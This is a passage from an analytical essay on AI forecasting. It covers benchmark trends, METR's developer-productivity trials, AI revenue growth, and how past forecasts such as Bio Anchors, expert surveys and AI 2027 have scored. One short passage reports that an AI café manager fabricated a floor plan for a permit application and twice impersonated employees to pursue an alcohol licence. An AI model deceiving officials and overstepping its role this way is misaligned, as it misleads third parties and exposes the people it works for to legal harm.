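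However, the S-curve makes every period look fast, so it can't explain why AI seemed to speed up in 2024. The ECI and METR's time horizon largely avoid the problem because they combine tasks of very different difficulty. In AXRP's episode 47 (2026), METR's David Rein cites this wider range as an advantage of time horizons over single benchmarks. A few tests passing through their steep phase together therefore can't explain the acceleration that Epoch AI measured in 2024.

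An AI's usefulness can jump for a related reason. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 13% of the time. Halving the error rate raises this to 37%, and halving it again raises it to 61%. At some point in this range, people can hand the task to the AI more quickly than they can do it themselves, and they change their habits within weeks.

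Rob Wiblin thinks this happened when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents slop and said they would take another decade to work. Two months later he compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. In February, the start-up founder Matt Shumer (2026) compared the moment to the weeks before Covid spread, and expected AI to be much bigger than Covid. Programmers were probably right that the tools had become far more useful to them. But the ECI had been rising at much the same rate since late 2024, so their change of opinion was poor evidence that progress had suddenly sped up.

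Opinion had been just as unreliable in the other direction, when the public took GPT-5 for a failure in August 2025 even though it was on trend. One reason, suggests the software engineer Sean Goedecke, is that people easily spot the mistakes of an AI less intelligent than they are but struggle to judge one that may be more intelligent. GPT-4 therefore seemed a huge advance on GPT-3, while an equal advance today might go unnoticed. This bias would make recent progress look too slow, so it can't explain why observers thought the models' dates were too late.

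Frequent releases add to the impression of speed. The lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. The top score rose 14 points a year, so each change added only about two points on average, but each gave a company the chance to announce the best model in the world. More companies competing at the same level would produce more such announcements even if progress were no faster.

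### Tasks that are easy to check

AI does best on tasks where a program can check the result, and these are also the easiest tasks to turn into benchmarks and demonstrations. One reason for this strong performance, covered in the earlier discussion of reasoning models, is that developers can train on such tasks automatically. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives another, which is that an AI can write its own tests as it works, run them, fix what fails and repeat this for as long as its budget lasts. Bad decisions do little harm, because the tests eventually expose them.

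The post's author had AI agents work almost unaided on two very large software projects and judged that they did three to twelve months' worth of useful work, though the code was poor. He estimated that the 50% time horizon on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. He had expected it to be about four times as long. On tasks picked at random from an AI company's work, he thought the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

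By these estimates, the horizon on the most favourable tasks is 40 to 60 times as long as on ordinary work at an AI company. That is between five and six doublings, or nearly two years of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Someone who judges AI by its most impressive programming feats would therefore overestimate its ability in ordinary work by about two years. The gap would take longer to close if AI improves more slowly at ordinary work. The author thinks that AI's judgement improves mainly through pretraining, which may progress two to three times more slowly than AI overall. At that speed, closing the gap would take about four to six years. This could explain a good part of a disagreement between forecasts of the late 2020s and the early 2030s, but not one between forecasts of the late 2020s and 2050.

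The author raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. He did not conclude that the demonstrations were misleading.

Other tests show how much worse AI does at work without clear instructions or quick feedback. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application, twice impersonated employees to try to get an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. A good manager wouldn't make these mistakes, though many cafés run by people also fail. After two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly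 because of rent.

These results show that AI is worse at such work, but not that it improves more slowly there. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, the amount the best models finished with rose tenfold within a year, from about $1,000 to about $10,000. That is still far below the more than $60,000 its designers think a good human player could make. Wiblin thinks the relative speed of progress on clean and messy tasks is one of the most important open questions in AI forecasting, and knows of no test that can settle it.

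### METR's trials with software developers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that directly compared impressions of speed with measurements (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who maintain large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

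Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could use any tool or none. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each.

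Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists to predict the result, and both groups were even further off, expecting a cut of nearly 40%.

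The developers reported their own working time for each task, so they knew roughly how long each one had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but not at predicting how AI would affect the time they took.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

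In an earlier study, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The researchers chose the task, whereas METR's developers chose work from projects they already knew.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. It had shortened tasks by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thought the true speedup was probably larger.

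The trial had become hard to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay, $50 an hour, probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how long any one task had taken.

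An outside reanalysis tested part of this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could evidently tell to some extent where AI would help, so leaving out the most promising tasks lowered the result. But the gain was modest even on the promising tasks that remained. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) concluded that newer models probably sped developers up materially, and that this type of trial could no longer measure by how much.

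People's estimates of their own gains are still much higher. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

The survey and the trials give very different estimates of how much AI helps, but much closer estimates of how fast its help has grown. The survey answers imply growth of about 1.5-fold in a year. The returning developers went from taking 1.19 times as long with AI as without it to taking 0.82 times as long, so AI-assisted work became about 1.45 times as fast relative to unassisted work. The match may be a coincidence, since the trial figure comes from ten people and the new recruits showed a much smaller benefit. But it illustrates why the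 2025 trial doesn't refute the impression of rapid progress. If people always overestimate AI's help by the same factor, they will still be right about how fast it is increasing.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

Trials of single tasks can't show whether companies get more done. For that, researchers have to follow developers' output over months.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The officer measured productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that colleagues have approved and added to the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Ten months after the announcement, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before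 it.

Not all of this rise was due to AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Output rose by about 44% in code repositories started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the latter estimate is uncertain. This fits METR's first trial, which used only old, large projects.

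The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Code review came under strain because each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while AI reviewed 84%. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. He et al. could not measure how valuable the extra code was.

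*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and measured output at several stages between writing code and releasing software. The figures below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

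| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage. This corresponds to ρ = −3 in the substitution function Davidson used, a far tighter bottleneck than his −0.5. With equal weights, unlimited growth in one input could raise output by at most 26%, whereas with Davidson's value output could at most quadruple. The estimate applies to ordinary software rather than AI research, and the bottleneck may loosen as AI takes over more of the reviewing, as it did at the company He and colleagues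 studied.

The gain was smaller still among users. The number of new apps rose in three of the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the additional apps were poor, or people hadn't found them yet. The study couldn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where much of the benefit may be.

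Other data also show limited results from wide use. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' contributions by only 3.6%.

The most relevant measure depends on the milestone. Bio Anchors forecasts AI that transforms economic growth, and releases and use are closer to that than lines of code are. An observer who saw code output multiply and expected the economy to grow at the same speed would be badly wrong. But releases and use respond late to AI progress. They would look much the same if AI were a few years from doing the whole job, because the stages that still need people would limit output until AI could do them too.

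### Patel and Erdil on impressive and useful AI

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that what models can do has become impressive as quickly as forecasters with short timelines expected, but that their usefulness has grown only as slowly as those with long timelines expected. He thinks models lack the basic ability to learn on the job.

Patel gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a type of immune cell or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel agrees, but thinks this misses the point because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, her next task will be different, and nobody can build a training programme for each small part of every job. He argues that people are valuable because they learn such tasks from a few corrections.

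Patel rejects the common reply that companies always take years to adopt new technology, calling it an excuse. He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that a human-like AI would be easier to take on than a person because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes and the company would know exactly what it was getting. If AI could do the work of office staff, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, companies would pay trillions for it. He put the AI companies' revenue at four orders of magnitude below that.

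Even so, he expected human-level AI within ten to twenty years. He predicted that by 2030 AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without having automated all office work, and that another missing ability would then become apparent.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all work that people can do remotely. Many of his colleagues expected this much sooner. He argued that they were extrapolating how impressive AI was, and that nobody knows how impressive it has to become before it can do every remote job. He preferred to extrapolate revenue.

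Erdil estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that could be done remotely, and asked when the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia would reach that level. Continued exponential growth would take it there in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter, and at that pace it would need centuries. He chose a path between the two, in which growth slows by about 30% with each doubling. He cited the internet industry as a precedent, because its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly after the crash of 2000. He put the chance of full automation within ten years at around 30%.

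Erdil also expected AI to lose much of its speed and cost advantage as it took on harder work. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the online research that OpenAI's agents did in 2025. Evolution put little pressure on brains to be good at arithmetic, so machines overtook them easily. On tasks that evolution did shape the brain for, Erdil expected AI to need at least as much computation as people do. Revenue per AI chip had also stayed flat since ChatGPT appeared, at about $10,000 a year, even though the models had improved enormously. Erdil reasoned that if the models were becoming much more useful, revenue per chip should have risen.

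Both arguments are explanations of why present systems earn so little, and such explanations have a mixed record. Epoch AI points out that a well-known 2013 study predicted automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency, which later methods made unnecessary. According to Wiblin, agents became far more useful at the end of 2025 without visible progress on the abilities that Patel and his guests had described as missing, including learning on the job.

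### Revenue and mathematics in 2026

Patel and Erdil both chose revenue as their measure, so its growth since they wrote is a fair test of their views. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Wiblin reported that by July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning more than $50 billion a year, and that over the previous six months their combined revenue had grown at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year. He expected it to pass $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, a level Patel had predicted for 2030.

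Erdil's method, applied to these figures, requires revenue to grow 400-fold, from $50 billion to $20 trillion. That would take until mid-2029 if revenue grew eightfold each year, until the end of 2031 if it tripled, and until early 2035 if it doubled. No industry has sustained eightfold growth at anything like this size, so the 2029 date is more a sign of how extreme the growth is than a forecast. But even yearly doubling gives a date ten years before Erdil's median.

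His evidence on revenue per chip has also weakened. If revenue grows eightfold a year while the world's AI computing capacity triples, each unit of capacity earns 2.7 times as much after a year. The price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. It rose even though better chips were available and computing had become about 30% cheaper each year over the previous decade. Companies evidently found more valuable uses for the same hardware. Anthropic also wasn't selling access to its models at a loss, since its gross margin on serving them had risen from 38% to more than 70%.

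Revenue can still overstate how much more work AI does. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. If other customers behave similarly, most revenue growth comes from customers using far more AI for each piece of work, and it will slow once they start looking for savings. Patel's contrast has therefore held up better for output than for revenue.

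Results in mathematics are also hard to dismiss. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Without using mathematical software, the model ruled out possible ways of disproving the conjecture until one remained, then kept working on that one until it succeeded.

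None of the usual distortions explains this. Nobody had chosen the problem for being nearly within AI's reach, and there was no score that could follow an S-curve. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without solving it, so the answer could not have been in the training data. They could also check the proof, which isn't possible with a person's feeling of having worked faster.

The circumstances favoured AI. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture was true, so few had tried to disprove it, and the disproof needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few people working on the problem would have known. A model trained on text from nearly every field has an advantage there. Mathematics also has unusually clear questions and answers, so a new proof is strong evidence that AI's abilities have grown, but much weaker evidence that AI will soon handle practical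 work such as managing a café's orders.

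## Scoring past forecasts for a consistent direction of error

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but hundreds of predictions about AI made months or a few years ahead have now passed their deadlines. If people who follow AI closely consistently underestimate progress over the next year or two, the same habit may have led them to set the inputs of their long-range models too low.

A single miss is weak evidence of bias, since even a good forecaster is sometimes surprised. A proper test takes many forecasts that give a probability to every possible result, and finds the percentile of each forecast at which the actual result fell. If the forecaster is well-calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster near the top, the forecaster expected too little progress, and if they cluster at both ends, the forecast ranges were too narrow.

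In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) ran this test on 69 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus. He found no bias overall, but the results differed by subject. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but the error was small enough to be due to chance.

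The overestimates may have little to do with AI training. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers that appear in six months depends on conference deadlines. Still, the split is a reason not to assume that people who underestimate test scores also underestimate inputs such as spending and hardware prices, from which Cotra built her model.

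### Expert surveys in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander checked their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers' median date was too late for six milestones and too early for six others. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

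Grace put the same questions to a mostly new group of experts in the summer of 2022. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before their median forecast dates. The earliest median date in the new survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet, and the fact that all nine came early doesn't show that the forecasts were consistently too late.

The experts' ranges are better evidence. The experts had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If the experts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should arrive that early, even once all 32 have been reached. Some of the eight errors reflect ignorance of what AI could already do more than bias about the future. For example, a poker program had beaten champions in 2019, but the experts surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2027. However, ChatGPT reached five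 other milestones three months after the survey ended, and the experts had expected those to take four to ten years.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June of each of the next four years. The table gives the results for the first year.

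| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The MATH result also shows how much luck can affect the scoring of a single forecast. Minerva, the model that raised the record from 7% to 50%, came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecast would have counted as too high.

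The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Its members put roughly a 75% chance on a score below 50% that year, but AI reached 50% in 2022. Steinhardt himself had been surprised in 2021 that anyone expected more than 50% by 2025.

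Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Metaculus did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again put far too little probability on an MMLU score that high. Experts who wrote down numbers did fairly well, although Steinhardt had thought, based on casual conversations, that experts were worse than forecasters at predicting AI. At least some people had therefore corrected the error within a year of seeing it.

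### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament whose forecasts Hadshar fed into Bio Anchors also asked about benchmarks. Participants answered 172 questions between June and October, and 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
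|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because a better general-purpose language model raises all four scores. If they were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' estimates about 1 in 500. If one breakthrough decided all four, the joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely result, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The four misses are therefore closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to four.

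The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. General caution about new technology therefore can't explain why their AI forecasts were too low.

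Hadshar's rerun of Bio Anchors with the superforecasters' assumptions gave a date of about 2090. Because the superforecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, that date deserves less weight than Cotra's.

It is doubtful how far this applies to dates decades away. The tournament's more and less accurate participants did not differ noticeably in their views about long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events that did not occur, for which "no change" is an excellent forecast.

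### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In a survey on the website AI Digest in late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
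|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a strong expert solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
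| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were close on the whole, with one clearly too low and one somewhat too high. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 72%. This helped people who answered late, because they already knew about a large part of the year's gains. On Cybench, some respondents did not extend the existing trend, and some expected companies to avoid publishing scores that might alarm people.

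The largest error was in the revenue forecasts. Part of it came from an outdated starting figure, as the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. People who were unusually confident about AI's technical progress underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about it, so their forecasts of AI's effects on society weren't consistently too low.

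Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. The group with longer timelines was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. A person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are weak evidence of when AI will be able to do everything.

Cotra placed third among the 421 forecasters. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts had been too high for almost every benchmark. Her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was too low. Forecasters are usually believed to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating practical use.

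### AI 2027, a forecast that ran ahead

AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025, is the best-documented case of a forecast that overestimated the pace of progress. For each of its numerical predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means exactly on pace. The average across the categories for 2025 was roughly 0.65.

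SWE-bench was one of the clearest misses. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose by only 2.5 points. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Total compute was mostly on pace, although the authors doubted that any leading company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5.

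The grade for METR's time horizon depends on which version of the forecast one uses. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as predicted in the published graph, which contained an error, but 1.04 times as fast as the forecasting model actually implied.

Their choice of average also affects the result. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. They preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and they thought AI's abilities were a better guide to the date.

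One of the lowest grades results from a revised estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before METR published its first trial with software developers, and the trial led them to lower that estimate. By the end of the year, AI was helping about as much as they had originally thought it did at the start. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project (2026) said that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, since AI's help had clearly grown during the year.

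In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a convenient single figure. Part of the rise may come from a change in the questions. The graders dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, but also the compute predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on pace. One of the graders later said on Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than before and valuation was about on trend. The biggest quantitative miss was the share of Americans who call technology the country's main problem. The graders also judged the mid-2026 story a miss because China had not merged its AI companies into one national project.

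AI 2027 has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, counting from April 2025, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75% of the pace, and without that slowdown, full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027.

Bio Anchors makes assumptions that imply effective compute grows by 0.56 orders of magnitude a year. The measured rate is 1.03, about 1.85 times as fast. The two comparisons use different measures, but Bio Anchors, the older forecast, had the larger proportional error. It also covers a much longer period, so the same proportional error shifts its predicted dates by far more years.

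The scenario also had AI progressing faster than its authors expected. When it was published, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, while one version of the model behind it gave December 2028. He had added time for mistakes he could not identify, and now thinks he was right to do so.

Other confident forecasts have mixed records. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". A two-year scorecard of the essay lists one clear miss, on open-source AI, and puts AI revenue well behind the $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched. The most generous estimate for March 2026 was about $60 billion. At the eightfold yearly growth that Wiblin reported for the first half of the year, revenue would reach $100 billion in another three months, so the sketch was wrong more about timing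 than about scale.

The yearly *State of AI Report* makes about ten predictions and grades them a year later. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. The misses can't show that the forecasts lagged behind progress, because each prediction names something that will happen within the year and fails only if the event comes too late or not at all. An event that arrives much sooner than expected still counts as a hit.

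### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year, including a median of 24 hours for METR's time horizon. She had withdrawn that median by early March, and her new guess was more than 100 hours. She had based the January figure on the trend from 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, which gave somewhat under 20 hours, and added a few hours in case recent progress was faster. Going from the 5 hours of Claude Opus 4.5 to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings, while going to more than 100 takes at least 4.4. Measured in doublings, she had expected about half as much progress in January as she did when she revised the forecast.

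Her forecast for the ECI has been more accurate. She expected the best score to rise from 154 to 169 during the year, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September. At 14 points a year, the index would end 2026 at about 172, a gain of 18 points compared with the 15 she predicted. Her median forecast for revenue was $110 billion a year, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. Wiblin's expectation of more than $200 billion is nearly twice her median but below her 80th percentile.

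She also chose ten tasks and estimated AI's chance of managing them by the end of the year, at about 80% for five and about 20% for five harder ones. In mid-August she scored them on Planned Obsolescence, using two AI models for much of the checking.

| Field | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
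| Planning | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a poor but playable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent story game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

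She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. At that pace, AI after seven months would be about where she had expected it to be in October or November. The count of tasks is weaker evidence than her overall judgement. She had expected AI to complete four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by August it had completed three of the easier ones and perhaps one of the harder ones.

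Mathematics accounted for most of the surprise, while planning and video progressed roughly as forecast. Cotra noted that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A birthday party, for example, has a guest list and a budget. Much of what people do at work is harder to specify, and her list includes no tasks of that kind.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters several times a year to track how their views change. In a 2026 survey, it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult competitive programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median forecasts for the hardest problems were low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of them by 2030.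 These forecasts can't be scored until then. The same is true of a question from the 2022 tournament, on which superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists.

### When the error changed direction

Grouping the forecasts by when people made them shows a pattern that no single exercise does.

| Forecasts | Made in | AI's abilities | Other measures |
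|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's first survey | 2016 | No clear direction | – |
| Metaculus questions | From 2019 | Too low | Compute and papers too high |
| Steinhardt's contest, first year | 2021 | Mostly too low | – |
| Grace's second survey | 2022 | Too low | – |
| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | Too low | Climate technology too high |
| AI Digest survey | 2024–2025 | Close | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
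| AI 2027 | 2025 | Mostly too high | Revenue slightly low, valuation too high |
| Cotra's forecasts | January 2026 | Too low, by varying amounts | Revenue probably too low |

Forecasts of AI's abilities from 2019 to 2022 were mostly too low, and Bio Anchors dates from the same period. After the surprises of 2022 and 2023, forecasters expected more, and their forecasts for 2025 were about right or too high. In early 2026, at least one of the best forecasters was too low again. Forecasters seem to have extended the pace they had most recently seen and fallen behind whenever that pace increased. A permanent tendency to expect too little would have made the forecasts for 2025 too low as well.

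### Fixed values where a range was needed

Marius Hobbhahn criticizes Bio Anchors for using fixed values for the price and algorithm trends. A fixed value is as likely to be too high as too low, so using one doesn't make forecasts consistently late. But it does keep the forecast from adjusting when new data arrive.

Suppose a forecaster in 2020 expects effective compute to grow by 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and gives this an uncertainty of s. Later measurements give 1.03, with an uncertainty of m. If both errors follow a bell curve, the forecaster should move towards the measurement by the fraction

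**s² / (s² + m²)**

The table uses m = 0.15 and shows how the forecaster's revised estimate changes the date when effective compute reaches 12 orders of magnitude above its 2020 level.

| Uncertainty the forecaster admits | Share of the distance moved | Revised yearly growth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 4-fold | 2040 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 7.2-fold | 2034 |

All three forecasters start with the same best guess and see the same measurement. The forecaster who admitted the most uncertainty moves the date by eight years. The one who used a fixed value doesn't move it at all, unless someone overwrites that value by hand, as Crox did.

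The scored forecasts also repeatedly gave ranges that were too narrow. Steinhardt thought the tournament's experts had roughly the right medians on MATH but were overconfident about how high the score could go. He said most beginners underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

### Adjusting the inputs until the date looks sane

Alexander suspects that forecasters who can choose many inputs tend to adjust them until the result looks sane. A date that looks sane in a given year is probably close to what other people already believe, so these forecasters would lag behind the evidence whenever other people did.

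Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the claim that people always put advanced AI about 30 years away, which is soon enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. Alexander looked for this pattern in Grace's surveys. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if experts had always put advanced AI the same number of years away, and not at all if they had always given the same year.

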